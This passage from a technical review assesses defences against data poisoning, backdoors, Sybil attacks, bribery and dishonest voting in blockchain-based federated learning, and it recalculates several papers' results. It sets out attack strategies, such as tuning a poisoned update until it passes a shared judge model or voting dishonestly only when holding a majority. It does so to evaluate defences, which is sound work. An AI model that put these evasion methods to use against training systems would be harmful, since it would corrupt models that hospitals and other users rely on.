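*Resilient Federated Chain* (García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, lets users choose both the aggregation rule inside the pools and the measure that decides the winner. Accuracy can mislead when some classes are rare, because a model can score well while ignoring them. It also does not reflect the model's confidence. The usual classification loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label, so it does reflect confidence and penalises confident mistakes heavily.

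The experiments used the three earlier datasets plus celebrity photographs, which the model had to classify as smiling or not smiling. Each client in the photograph task held pictures of only one person, so the data were non-IID. Training lasted 100 rounds, with 75 clients per round. The pools tried plain averaging, Krum, averaging the five best updates as in Multi-Krum, and the simpler total-distance rule that two colluding attackers can defeat.

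Without attackers, robust aggregation was sometimes expensive. On CIFAR-10, competing pools reached 96% accuracy with averaging but only 84% with Krum. When attackers with false labels entered one pool, averaging across competing pools still gave 91% to 99% on all four datasets, while the ordinary server's final accuracy fell to 46% on the celebrity photographs and about 10% on two other datasets. When they entered every pool, the results were as follows, with loss deciding the winner:

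| System | Celebrity photographs | CIFAR-10 | Fashion MNIST | EMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing pools | 51% | 16% | 79% | 94% |
| Competing pools with Krum | 89% | 84% | 88% | 97% |
| Server with Krum | 84% | 84% | 84% | 96% |

Krum again provided most of the protection, but the competition made the models less prone to confident mistakes. On Fashion MNIST, the final loss was 0.57 with pools and Krum, compared with 1.69 with Krum on a server. Choosing the winner by loss instead of accuracy made little difference to whether an attack succeeded.

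The backdoor results are harder to interpret. When every pool was attacked, pools with Krum gave the attacker's answer on 78% of the EMNIST images in the backdoor test and 58% of the CIFAR-10 images, compared with 98% and 88% without Krum. García-Márquez and colleagues still count the defence as a success because the loss on the backdoor test was very high (12.06 for EMNIST with Krum). They take this to mean that the model gave the attacker's answers with low confidence, so a user could filter them out with a confidence threshold.

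If they used the standard loss, that explanation cannot be right. The model's chosen class among ten has a probability of at least 0.1, so an answer that matches the attacker's label adds at most $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.3$ to the loss. To bring the average up to 12.06, the other 22% of images must have had an average loss of at least

$$\frac{12.06 - 0.78 \times 2.3}{0.22} \approx 47$$

The high loss therefore came from images on which the model very confidently rejected the attacker's label, and it shows little about the model's confidence on the other 78%. Many of the test images may have had labels that a clean model would also give them. If so, the backdoor may have failed, but the published figures are not enough to tell.

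### A judge trained on public data

*FIDELIS* (Carney, Dagher and colleagues, 2025) uses held-out data to look for unusual training behaviour instead of low accuracy. The person who requests a model supplies its initial version and a public dataset. Each client trains on that dataset and records how the gradients change from one batch to the next. For each batch, the client calculates nine statistics, such as the mean, the range and the skew. It then summarises each statistic with five numbers, giving 45 numbers per training run. After repeating this several times, the client uses the results to train an isolation forest, an algorithm that divides data at random and treats points that are easy to separate from the rest as anomalies.

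Carney and colleagues call the trained forest a judge model. Since a malicious client could submit a useless judge, the clients test every candidate on a clean part of the public data and vote for those that classify that data as normal. They encrypt their votes and decrypt only the totals, so nobody can adjust a vote after seeing the others. The clients use the winning judge throughout training. In each round, every client runs every update on the public test data, calculates the 45 numbers without changing the model, and applies the judge. An update needs more than half the votes to enter the average.

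Carney and colleagues trained a model to tell cats from dogs, starting from a network already trained on other images. There were 50, 100 or 150 clients with 800 pictures each, and malicious clients relabelled dogs as cats in 35% of their data. With a quarter of the clients malicious, the judge caught 95% to 100% of poisoned updates from the sixth epoch on. The model's accuracy stayed above 98% with up to 35% malicious clients. They did not report the accuracy of an undefended model, so it is unclear how much of this accuracy was due to the judge.

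The judge also rejected many honest updates. Its F1 score, which combines the share of poisoned updates it caught with the share of its accusations that were correct, was mostly between 70% and 75%. Even if it caught every poisoned update and had an F1 score of 75%, its precision $p$ would satisfy

$$0.75 = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

so $p = 0.6$. Among 100 clients, the judge would flag all 25 malicious ones and about 17 of the 75 honest ones.

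All clients in FIDELIS can use the judge, so an attacker could try out an update privately and adjust it until it passes. Carney and colleagues considered only attackers who flip labels. Every client also checks every update, so 150 clients need 22,500 checks per round, though Carney and colleagues suggest that small groups could share the work.

### Backdoors that leave accuracy unchanged

A clean test set rarely contains a backdoor's trigger, so an accuracy test can detect the backdoor only indirectly. If the trigger is a natural feature, such as a green car, the test set may include a few examples. But a backdoor that affects one image in 1,000 lowers accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, and VBFL allows a gap of eight points.

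García-Márquez and colleagues suggest that competing pools kept the backdoor out because learning it interfered slightly with the main task, making the poisoned pool less accurate than its clean rivals. This difference in accuracy may be too small to rely on. With 2,000 test images, a measured accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so a backdoored model that is only slightly worse than its rivals can still win. Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted backdoors without reducing accuracy on the main task, and such a model would have a fair chance of winning any round. Adding triggered images to the test set would help only if the validators already knew the trigger.

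### Who supplies the test data

When validators test updates on private data, nobody else can check their votes. Abed and colleagues raise this objection to VBFL and LBFL, whose ledgers record each vote but not the data behind it. If one hospital reports that an update is 70% accurate and the others report 85%, it may be lying or may have different patients. The ledger proves that the hospital cast the vote, but recomputing the accuracy would require the records that federated learning is supposed to keep private.

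A shared test set solves that problem, since every node can repeat the test and get the same score. Abed and colleagues cite T-BFL, which gives all nodes the same public dataset, but point out that a group of hospitals cannot assume that a suitable one exists. Whoever chooses the test set can also influence every later decision. In FIDELIS, the person who requests the model supplies the dataset. If it contains false labels, the clients will agree on misleading scores, so the test data become a new single point of failure. A published test set also lets a miner train on it and win a competition with a model that does worse on new data. Keeping the test set secret until the miners have committed to their models would prevent this, but only the first time the set is used.

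Either kind of test set can be unfair to honest clients with unusual data. Suppose that 95% of the test cases involve a common disease and 5% a rare one. An update from a specialist clinic raises accuracy on the rare disease from 40% to 80% but lowers it on the common one from 92% to 89%. The overall change, in percentage points, is

$$0.05 \times 40 - 0.95 \times 3 = -0.85$$

A strict accuracy test would reject the update, although it doubles the model's accuracy on the rare disease. If the test data contained equal numbers of both kinds of case, the same update would raise accuracy by 18.5 points. In BFLC, the bias can also reinforce itself when the highest-scoring devices form the next committee. Devices whose data resemble the committee's tend to score well, so they join it and then favour similar devices. Li and colleagues acknowledge that electing the committee this way may make data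 sampling more uneven. They also discuss choosing the committee at random from the devices that passed, which draws on more varied data but makes it easier for disguised attackers to join.

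## Voting with staked tokens

Validators who test models on private data can lie about the results, since nobody else can repeat the test. *Defending Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning with Blockchain* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023; published in *IEEE Transactions on Artificial Intelligence* in 2024) describes a system meant to make lying expensive. Clients deposit tokens before they train or vote, and the losing side of each vote forfeits its deposits. In Biscotti and BlockDFL, stake mainly improves a client's chance of a committee seat, but in this system the selection is random and the tokens serve only as money that a client can lose.

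### One round of proposing and voting

At the start of each round, the system randomly picks some clients as proposers and others as voters. Each deposits a fixed number of tokens, and a client that can no longer afford the deposit permanently loses access. The proposers train the current global model on their own data and upload the results. The blockchain computes the weighted average of these results, which is only a candidate until the vote.

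Each voter $k$ downloads the candidate and measures its score, such as its accuracy, on a private test set. It then votes

$$v_k^t = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } s_k^t \ge (1-\varepsilon)\, s_k^{t-1} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $s_k^t$ is the candidate's score, $s_k^{t-1}$ is the score from the previous round, and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance, which Dong and colleagues set to 0.05. A voter that measured 0.900 last time therefore accepts anything from 0.855 up. They found that too small a tolerance made training oscillate, while too large a one left most of the malicious clients in the system. If the votes add up to more than zero, the candidate becomes the new global model. Otherwise the smart contract discards it.

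Each score is compared only with the previous one, so small losses can add up. Ten successive drops of 5% would lower the score from 0.90 to 0.54 without failing a vote, although honest updates in the same rounds would push it back up.

Proposers and voters have separate deposits, $\gamma_p$ and $\gamma_v$. When the vote rejects a candidate, every proposer forfeits $\gamma_p$ to a pool. When it accepts one, the proposers get their deposits back and divide whatever is in the pool. Voters in the majority get their deposits back and divide those of the minority. If $P$ is the amount in the pool and $n_p$ the number of proposers, the changes in a client's balance are

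$$\text{proposer: } \begin{cases} +P/n_p & \text{if accepted} \\ -\gamma_p & \text{if rejected} \end{cases} \qquad \text{voter: } \begin{cases} +\dfrac{n_{\text{minority}}}{n_{\text{majority}}}\,\gamma_v & \text{in the majority} \\ -\gamma_v & \text{in the minority} \end{cases}$$

Suppose each proposer and each voter deposits eight tokens. If a candidate from five proposers fails, they lose 40 tokens in total, and the next five proposers to succeed receive eight each. If 30 voters accept a candidate and 15 reject it, the 30 split the 15 voters' deposits, which total 120 tokens, and gain four each.

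Tokens only move between clients, so voters earn nothing from a unanimous vote, however much computing the test required. Voters who always accept without testing also earn nothing in such a round, but they lose their deposits whenever the others reject the candidate, so the rule discourages skipping the test. However, it rewards agreeing with the majority even when the majority is wrong. A hospital with unusual patients might correctly find that a new model works worse for those patients, vote against it and lose its deposit.

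### Loan defaults and chest X-rays

In the main experiment, Dong and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict whether borrowers would repay their loans, using public records from the lender Lending Club. They divided the training data equally among 50 clients and gave each one 64 tokens. In every round, five clients proposed updates and the other 45 voted. Malicious proposers trained on wrong labels but kept their parameters close to those of the last global model, which made their updates harder to notice.

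The second experiment used 60,000 chest X-rays and a much larger network to recognise the ten most common diseases in the collection. The data were non-IID, and the deposit was 32 tokens, half of each client's starting balance. The score was the AUROC, averaged over the ten diseases. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with a disease above a random patient without it, and guessing gives 0.5. For the loan experiment, Dong and colleagues describe the score as accuracy but label the learning curves as AUROC.

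The table gives averages over five runs with different random seeds. Without attackers, ordinary federated averaging scored 0.975 on the loan data and 0.695 on the X-ray data.

| Malicious clients | Loans, no defence | Loans, staked voting | X-rays, no defence | X-rays, staked voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.963 | 0.965 | 0.677 | 0.683 |
| 20% | 0.946 | 0.969 | 0.640 | 0.688 |
| 30% | 0.801 | 0.952 | 0.594 | 0.676 |
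| 40% | 0.709 | 0.955 | 0.483 | 0.673 |

The defence made little difference with 10% malicious clients. With 40%, it kept the loan score at 0.955, while the undefended score averaged 0.709 and varied greatly between runs (standard deviation 0.266). On the X-rays, the undefended model did no better than guessing. Dong and colleagues say that the defence helped more on the X-rays than on the loans, which is true in absolute terms only with 10% or 20% malicious clients. They chose the ten diseases so that every client could have examples of all of them, which makes the data less uneven than at real specialist clinics.

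The experiments compare staked voting only with undefended averaging. They do not test Krum or the median, nor do they test a vote without deposits, which would separate the effect of the deposits from that of the vote. In the loan experiment, proposers' deposits of 2 and 32 tokens led to about the same final accuracy, which suggests that much of the effect came from rejecting bad candidates.

FLock.io, which is building a blockchain platform for training AI models, partly funded the research. Dong and colleagues thank two FLock employees for the experimental simulation. SiliconANGLE (2024) identifies one co-author, Jiahao Sun, as the company's chief executive and reports that it had raised $6 million in seed funding. FLock's *FL Alliance* presents a product based on the paper, so the company has a commercial interest in these results.

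### The theorem about dishonest votes

Dong and colleagues also offer a proof that a rational attacker should not vote dishonestly. Let $r$ be the share of voters who are malicious, and suppose that they all vote against the honest voters. If $r$ is below one half, each malicious voter loses $\gamma_v$. If it is above one half, they divide the honest voters' deposits, and each gains

$$\frac{1-r}{r}\,\gamma_v$$

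With 60% of the votes, for example, each gains two thirds of a deposit. The proof then averages the result over all values of $r$. Attackers lose a full deposit over half of that range, so their average return is

$$R = \left(-\frac{1}{2} + \int_{1/2}^{1} \Bigl(\frac{1}{r} - 1\Bigr)\, dr\right)\gamma_v = (\ln 2 - 1)\,\gamma_v \approx -0.307\,\gamma_v$$

Since a dishonest vote costs about 0.307 of a deposit on average, Dong and colleagues conclude that malicious voters would eventually lose all their tokens.

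This average treats every value of $r$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely, so attackers have a majority half the time. Random selection would instead keep $r$ close to the malicious share of all clients, which the paper assumes is below one half. With 20 malicious clients out of 50, attackers could never hold more than 20 of the 45 votes, so a dishonest voter would always lose the full deposit if the honest voters were united. If attackers held 60% of the votes in every round, dishonest voting would always pay, and the honest voters would run out of tokens. The average of −0.307 describes neither case, and the protection depends on the assumption of an honest majority.

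Attackers who can count their accomplices could do even better by voting dishonestly only when they have a majority, which would keep the gains and avoid the losses. Under the theorem's assumptions, this would earn them $(\ln 2 - 0.5)\,\gamma_v$, or about 0.193 of a deposit per round. The proof does not cover this strategy because it treats attackers as honest if they behave well while waiting for an opportunity.

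It also counts only the tokens that change hands inside the system. A bank that would gain more from a rival's bad model than it would lose in deposits could rationally vote dishonestly every time. An outsider could also pay others to do so. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a bribe that may cost the briber nothing. The briber promises to compensate anyone who votes falsely, but only if the honest side wins. Voting falsely is then more profitable no matter how the others vote, and if enough voters accept the offer, the false side wins and the briber owes nothing.

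In the system of Dong and colleagues, a briber could sway voters by promising each of them twice the deposit if they vote falsely and lose. A voter who does so loses one deposit and misses out on a share of the losers' deposits, which is always worth less than one deposit. With 45 voters, at most 22 could vote falsely and still lose, so the briber would need funds equal to 44 deposits. Buterin notes that larger deposits make this more expensive. The Ethereum Foundation post *On Anti-Pre-Revelation Games* (2015) adds that taking the minority's deposits makes voters wary of invitations to collude, because the person inviting them may plan to vote the other way and collect their money. But it points out that smart contracts let colluders bind themselves to their promises.

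Dong and colleagues tested the theorem in a simulation in which every proposer was honest and malicious voters always voted dishonestly. The malicious voters' average balance fell to zero within about 40 epochs. In the experiments that followed, malicious clients sent harmful updates but voted honestly, so they helped reject each other's updates. With 40% malicious clients, an average round has two malicious proposers and 18 malicious voters. If those 18 had voted to accept a poisoned candidate, five mistaken votes among the 27 honest voters would have been enough to accept it, a risk that the score of 0.955 does not reflect.

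### Honest proposers in rejected rounds

The vote accepts or rejects the combined model, so all five proposers keep or lose their deposits together. If $M$ of the 50 clients are malicious, the chance that all five proposers are honest is

$$\binom{50-M}{5} \Big/ \binom{50}{5}$$

This is about 58% when 10% of clients are malicious, 31% at 20%, 15% at 30% and 7% at 40%. At 40%, an honest proposer has at least one malicious partner in 89% of its turns.

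Dong and colleagues report that most rounds passed the vote. Training would have made little progress if voters had rejected every round with a malicious proposer. In the run with the fewest malicious clients (10%), the first rejection came around epoch 32. About 13 of the first 31 rounds would be expected to include a malicious proposer, so poisoned updates must have passed repeatedly, and the clients that sent them got their deposits back. The honest updates in the same average probably diluted the poison enough to keep the drop in score within the 5% tolerance.

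The deposits therefore distinguish honest from malicious clients only over many rounds. Suppose that 40% of clients are malicious and that voters reject every round with at least three malicious proposers. A malicious proposer would then lose its deposit in 51% of its turns and an honest one in 18%. The malicious clients' balances would run down faster, but each client proposes in only about one round in ten, and some honest clients would lose deposits unusually often by chance. Larger deposits remove malicious clients sooner, but Dong and colleagues found that when there were many malicious clients, larger deposits could also make honest proposers run out of tokens sooner. The model then loses those honest clients' data.

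Voting on each update separately, as validators do in Chen and colleagues' VBFL, would let the system punish only the clients responsible. With five proposers and 45 voters, this would take 225 tests per round instead of 45. Individual updates are also harder to judge, since in VBFL even updates from honest clients lowered accuracy. Testing the combined model avoids that problem but means punishing the proposers as a group.

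### Rewards for claimed data

Staked voting also gives clients little reason to contribute good data. All the proposers in an accepted round receive the same share of the pool, so a free-rider that returns the global model unchanged earns as much as a client that trained on a million records. Gabrielli and colleagues suggest further research on incentives that resist manipulation.

The simplest alternative is to pay clients by the amount of data they use. In BlockFL, each device's miner rewards it in proportion to the number of examples it claims to hold, so a device could earn more by exaggerating. Miners check training times to try to catch this. But Kim and colleagues also make a miner's reward proportional to the total its devices claim, which gives the miner a financial reason to let false claims pass unless other miners check them too.

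A client that exaggerates how much data it has also gains weight in the average, and *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) points out that nobody verifies the claim. If one of ten clients with equal amounts of data claims to have three times as much, its weight rises from 10% to 25%. Dong and colleagues' system weights clients the same way, so a malicious proposer could try this too, although their experiments gave all clients equal amounts of data.

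*Local Data Quantity-Aware Weighted Averaging for Federated Learning with Dishonest Clients* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of a client overstating how much data it holds. The experiment had 100 clients, ten of which trained in each round, and one client claimed three times its actual amount of data. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 2.6% to 3.8%, depending on the training algorithm, even though the client did not falsify the data itself.

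Their remedy, FedDua, estimates the true number of examples from the training itself. During one pass over the data, the parameters change by approximately the learning rate times the average gradient times the number of steps, so dividing the total change by the learning rate and the average gradient gives an estimate of the number of steps. Multiplying that by the batch size gives the number of examples. Since gradients point in different directions, a small extra network on the client predicts a correction factor, which the server compares with values it has learned to expect. FedDua restored almost all the lost accuracy. However, the client supplies both the gradient and the correction factor, and the experiment did not test a client that falsified those too.

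### Rewards for measured contribution

*FedCoin* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2020) pays clients for improving the model rather than for the amount of data they claim to have. A central server still combines the updates, so the single point of failure in training remains. Miners on a blockchain calculate each client's contribution, and the blockchain distributes the payments. Whoever wants the model deposits a budget, which might be split 70% to the clients, 10% to the server and 20% to the miners.

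The measure is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work. If $v(C)$ is the quality of a model built from the updates of a group of clients $C$, the Shapley value of client $i$ among $n$ clients is

$$\varphi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all clients. This is the average improvement that client $i$ brings when clients join one at a time, taken over every possible order. Three clients can join in six orders, but for 100 clients the number of orders has 158 digits, so an exact calculation is impossible.

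FedCoin's miners therefore sample orders at random and calculate the change in loss as each client joins. Each miner keeps a running average of the results and broadcasts it to the others. If $S$ is a miner's list of estimated values and $\bar{S}$ is the average of all the lists it has received, it may publish the next block once

$$\lVert S - \bar{S} \rVert \le D$$

where $D$ sets the difficulty. The other miners repeat this comparison, check the published average against their own and confirm that the block extends the longest chain. The winner receives the clients' money together with its own fee and divides the former among clients with positive values. Its calculation replaces the puzzle of proof of work, but the checks on the block do not include whether the winner has paid the clients correctly.

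Liu and colleagues tested FedCoin on MNIST with 100 clients in ten groups. Clients in the first group had images of all ten digits, those in the second had nine, and so on down to one. The clients' estimated values fell steadily from group to group and were positive only for those with six or more digits. The others received nothing, although their data were genuine, so a specialist clinic could go unpaid for honest work. FedCoin also does not fine clients with negative values, so an attacker risks only its reward.

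At high difficulty, FedCoin's winning miner sampled about 2,500 client orderings before publishing a block. With 100 clients, the winner alone would run 250,000 model evaluations, whereas a vote in Dong and colleagues' system takes 45 tests. Liu and colleagues estimate that FedCoin can tolerate collusion by up to half of the miners. But if the server runs several tasks in parallel, a group with more than a quarter of the computing power can profit by withholding blocks, so they recommend running tasks one at a time.

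Clients can also manipulate the Shapley value by copying their data. Suppose two clients hold equivalent data, and either dataset alone is enough to train a model worth 100 tokens. Each client has a Shapley value of 50. If one registers a second identity with the same data, the 100 tokens are split equally three ways and that client collects 66.7. With nine identities, it collects 90. *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) proves that the Shapley value is open to this manipulation whenever additional data bring diminishing returns. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) demonstrated it with handwritten digits, where each copy increased the cheating party's combined payment and reduced the honest party's. *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*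 (2026) adds that clients may split their data to earn more, which makes the global model worse.

Other measures resist copying but have their own drawbacks. Han and colleagues also study the Banzhaf value, which averages the improvement a client brings to every group of other clients, weighting all groups equally. In the example above, it gives each of the two original clients 50 tokens. If one client then makes a copy of itself, each of the three identities gets 25, so the cheat still receives 50 in total. However, the payments now add up to only 75 tokens, and the honest client loses half of its income.

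A client with poor data can also make its update look valuable. Some systems have no test data and rate a client's contribution by how closely its update resembles the new global model. *ACE* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack in which the client predicts the next global model from the last few and sends an update that points towards it. The prediction takes far less computing than training. The attack worked against five methods of measuring contributions, including one based on Shapley values, and none of six countermeasures was adequate. It did not reduce the final model's accuracy, so voters who check only for a drop in accuracy would have no reason to reject the update.

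### Rewards for agreement

Witt, Toyoda and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning*, pay clients for agreeing with one another more often than chance would predict, which requires no correct answers. Clients report on many small tasks, such as the class of an image in a shared collection or whether a particular parameter should go up or down. For a task $k$, two clients with reports $r_1$ and $r_2$ each receive

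$$\mathbb{1}\{r_1^k = r_2^k\} - \mathbb{1}\{r_1^p = r_2^q\}$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the reports match and 0 if they do not, and $p$ and $q$ are two other tasks, one for each client. If yes and no are equally common, two perfectly accurate clients always agree on the same task and agree half the time on different ones, so they earn 0.5 per task on average. A client that always answers yes agrees equally often in both cases and earns nothing, while one that reverses every answer earns −0.5 when paired with an honest client.

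An older rule, Correlated Agreement, uses everyone's reports to estimate which pairs of answers tend to occur together and rewards those pairs, even if the answers are opposites. In an experiment by Witt and colleagues, a client that reversed its answers damaged the model and still received the full reward. Their own rule gave that client a smaller reward than the others. It also takes little computation, because it needs to compare each client with only a few others.

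Like staked voting, this rule depends on an honest majority. If most clients reversed their answers, the honest ones would lose money. When applied to updates, the rule also compares only the direction in which each parameter moves, so a client that multiplied an honest update by 100 would receive the same reward.

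## Dishonest validators and fake identities

Participants who judge one another's work can lie about it. In a bad-mouthing attack, validators vote against valid updates, for example to damage a rival hospital's reputation or push it out of the group. They can also approve harmful updates from accomplices, as malicious committee members did in the experiment by Li and colleagues. Whoever combines the accepted updates can ignore the votes and publish a different model. Some attackers behave well until they have enough stake or reputation to be chosen for these roles. Others use a Sybil attack, registering many false identities to outvote everyone else.

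### What the limits on attackers count

Defences against these attacks all assume a limit on the attackers' share, but what is being shared differs. Byzantine fault-tolerant voting works only if fewer than a third of the computers keeping the ledger are hostile. Proof of work requires honest nodes to hold most of the computing power, and stake-based systems require them to hold most of the tokens, often two thirds. Krum and the median need most updates to come from honest clients.

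A system can meet one of these limits and break another. Suppose ten hospitals each run one ledger node and train on their own records. If six hospitals train on false labels but all ten nodes follow the protocol, the nodes will agree on a correctly computed median, but six of the ten updates behind it will be poisoned. If every hospital has clean data but four nodes are hostile, the six honest nodes cannot reach the seven votes they need, so training can stop.

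In its largest test, *Enhancing Split Learning with Sharded and Blockchain-Enabled SplitFed Approaches* (2025) made 47% of 36 nodes malicious, just below the 51% that an attacker typically needs to take over a blockchain. The malicious nodes sent poisoned updates, and those with committee seats voted for the updates that performed worst. The committee system's performance did not suffer, but the 51% threshold concerns control of the chain and does not indicate how many poisoned updates a model can tolerate.

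Tests of malicious servers can also be too easy. *A Blockchain-empowered Multi-Aggregator Federated Learning Architecture in Edge Computing* (2023) relies on the one-third limit and describes a test with one malicious server among five. That server neither trained nor answered messages, and on average produced fewer than one of 40 blocks. A silent server behaves like a crashed one, so the test provides little evidence about servers that lie.

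### How PoCQ makes votes checkable

Abed and colleagues designed PoCQ (Proof of Contribution Quality) so that other nodes can check a validator's vote. Its validators compare each update with the others instead of relying on private test data, as validators in VBFL and LBFL do. They also publish the figures behind each vote.

In each round, every client trains the global model and publishes a signed hash of its update, along with the norm, or size, of the change in each weight matrix. The network in the experiments had four matrices, so four numbers summarise about 1.66 million parameters. Clients reveal their updates only after the block containing these commitments has closed, so an attacker cannot adjust its update to fit the honest ones from the same round.

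The hash of the previous block assigns each client four to six validators, who are clients themselves. Each validator judges about five clients and therefore already holds a small sample of the round's updates. To judge client $i$, it compares that client's update $u_i$ with the rest of the sample and its own update, using two measures:

$$r_\ell = \frac{\lVert u_{i,\ell} \rVert}{\operatorname{median}_j \lVert u_{j,\ell} \rVert}, \qquad \phi = \frac{u_i \cdot d}{\lVert u_i \rVert\, \lVert d \rVert}$$

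Here $u_{i,\ell}$ is the part of the update that belongs to matrix $\ell$, and $d$ is the coordinate-wise median of the other updates. The ratio $r_\ell$ compares sizes, and the cosine $\phi$ compares directions. The validator rejects the update if at least two of the four ratios fall outside the range from 0.1 to 2.5, or if the cosine is below −0.1.

An honest client with unusual data may change one matrix far more than its peers, so the rule allows one unusual ratio. Added noise makes several ratios too large. Reversing the sign of every parameter leaves the ratios unchanged but reverses the sign of the cosine. In one set of runs, honest updates had an average cosine of 0.226, so a typical update would have a cosine of about −0.23 after reversal and fail the test.

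The validator signs and publishes its vote together with the ratios and the cosine. Votes count in proportion to the validators' reputations, and an update needs more than half of the total.

### Proof and suspicion

Penalties in PoCQ depend on the strength of the evidence. The network permanently removes a client if its revealed update does not match the published hash or norms, or if its hash repeats one that it or another client submitted earlier. It also removes a validator whose vote contradicts the published figures. For example, a validator might vote against a hospital while publishing ratios between 0.8 and 1.3 and a cosine of 0.2. Those figures pass both tests, so the vote is provably false. Inventing ratios would not hide this, because any node can recalculate them from the published norms.

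A client whose update fails can challenge the vote. The validator must then disclose the updates it used, because they are needed to recalculate the cosine. If the client loses the challenge, its reputation falls. This procedure can reveal who lied, but it also lets more parties see other clients' updates.

A rejected update is only grounds for suspicion, since honest clients with unusual data can fail the tests too. Reputation $R$ starts at 0.5, stays fixed for five rounds and then changes after each round:

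$$R \leftarrow 0.9R \pm 0.1$$

The sign is positive if the client's update passes and negative if it fails, and $R$ always stays between 0 and 1. A client whose $R$ drops below 0.1 is suspended for five rounds, and repeat suspensions last 10, 20 and 40 rounds. Three rejections in a row are enough to suspend a client that starts at 0.5, while a client with a perfect reputation can have five in a row without being suspended.

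Only a client whose update failed can challenge a vote, so nobody can challenge a validator that invents a favourable cosine similarity for an accomplice's reversed update. The accomplice still needs a majority of its committee's votes. With equal reputations and a committee of five validators, at least three of them would be fellow attackers about 1% of the time with four attackers among 20 nodes, and about 34% of the time with nine.

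The published hash covers the update but not its author's identity, so a rival that intercepts a commitment could try to record the same hash first and make the real author look like the copier. Abed and colleagues state that an honest node cannot trigger any grounds for removal, but they do not discuss this case.

### PoCQ compared with VBFL, LBFL and Krum

Digregorio, Bleggi and colleagues (2025) complain in *FedBlockParadox* that inconsistent test settings make blockchain designs hard to compare. Abed and colleagues ran PoCQ and six alternatives on the same simulated network of 20 nodes for 50 rounds. The model sorted images of colon tissue from the PathMNIST collection into nine classes. Four of the nodes were malicious and either added random noise, reversed the signs of their updates, or used one of three attacks (LIE, Min-Max and Fang) that calculate a harmful update from the honest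 ones.

The other methods had some help in the comparison. Krum and the trimmed mean had access to every update and to the true number of attackers. VBFL and LBFL used more lenient thresholds on non-IID data, because their published thresholds rejected almost every honest update and training stalled.

The accuracy figures below are averaged over the five attacks and one run without attackers, and the shares of excluded updates over the five attacks only. Krum, the trimmed mean and the median have no exclusion share because they do not evaluate individual clients.

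| Method | Accuracy, non-IID | Accuracy, IID | Honest updates excluded, non-IID | Honest updates excluded, IID | Poisoned updates excluded, non-IID | Poisoned updates excluded, IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoCQ | 76.83% | 78.17% | 1.1% | 0.2% | 39.3% | 40.9% |
| VBFL | 76.13% | 78.04% | 7.7% | 35.7% | 28.9% | 34.3% |
| LBFL | 70.96% | 77.65% | 76.5% | 45.6% | 57.6% | 61.6% |
| Krum | 45.97% | 67.14% | – | – | – | – |
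| Trimmed mean | 73.95% | 77.95% | – | – | – | – |
| Median | 72.50% | 77.21% | – | – | – | – |
| No defence | 74.91% | 77.42% | – | – | – | – |

PoCQ's clearest advantage is that it rarely excludes honest updates. LBFL caught more poisoned updates, but on non-IID data it also excluded three quarters of the honest ones. Krum did badly on non-IID data because it keeps a single client's update, and no client had a representative sample. PoCQ's accuracy is less than one percentage point higher than VBFL's, and the published counts imply only one run per attack, so the difference may be due to chance.

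The results behind these averages varied widely by attack. On non-IID data, PoCQ excluded 93% of the noisy updates and 91% of the sign-reversed ones, but only 7.5% of those from Fang, 5% from Min-Max and none from LIE, because these three attacks imitate honest updates. They did little damage with four attackers, and plain averaging still reached 77.02% under LIE. Most of PoCQ's advantage over plain averaging came from sign reversal, under which plain averaging fell to 67.94% while PoCQ stayed at 77.21%.

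Across the five non-IID attack runs, PoCQ suspended 8 of 20 attackers and 4 of 80 honest nodes, counting each node once per run. VBFL excluded 12 attackers and 25 honest nodes, and LBFL excluded 12 attackers and 42 honest nodes. When a hospital leaves the group, the group loses its data, so removing an honest hospital can do more harm than letting a weak attacker stay.

A PoCQ validator took 125 milliseconds per round to check updates, compared with 253 in LBFL and 1,530 in VBFL, whose validators retrain models. But PoCQ needs more signatures, and verifying them took another 171 milliseconds, so the whole protocol took 296 milliseconds, almost the same as LBFL's 308. This added about 8% to the length of a round, in which local training took about 3.6 seconds.

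### Nine dishonest validators, and ten reversed updates

In further tests on non-IID data, three, six or nine of the 20 nodes voted against every update they judged. PoCQ removed all of them and no honest nodes. Accuracy was 75.80% with nine dishonest validators and 77.59% without attackers. In every case, the evidence was that the vote did not match the published figures. The tests therefore did not measure how well challenges would work against validators that published a false cosine.

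PoCQ also removed all four free-riders when they resubmitted an old update or copied another client's exactly. It removed only two when they slightly altered the old updates and none when they slightly altered the copies, though the altered copies barely affected accuracy. Commitments should prevent a client from seeing a neighbour's update in time to copy it, so copying would probably require a leak or an accomplice.

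Abed and colleagues then increased the number of poisoners to 6, 8, 10 and 11. PoCQ withstood random noise even from 11 of the 20 nodes, with accuracy falling from 77.2% to 73.1%. Reversed updates, unlike independent noise, pull the median in a particular direction. With eight nodes reversing their updates, accuracy was still 77.6%, although PoCQ excluded 11% of honest updates. With ten, it excluded 96% of honest updates and accuracy fell to 13.2%, barely above guessing. VBFL and LBFL also failed, with accuracies of 18.6% and 4.7%.

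Larger committees did not help because they still reflected the attackers' share of the network. Abed and colleagues put the limit on attackers at fewer than half of the nodes. They suggest that tolerating more would require an outside reference, such as a clean dataset, which would bring back a trusted party.

Below that limit, a mixed attack still reduced accuracy to 67.72%. Six nodes voted against everyone while four others sent poisoned updates made with the Fang attack. PoCQ removed all six false voters, but this raised the poisoners' share from 4 of 20 nodes to 4 of 14. It also suspended four honest nodes, leaving four poisoners among ten active nodes.

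### Aggregators that publish a false model

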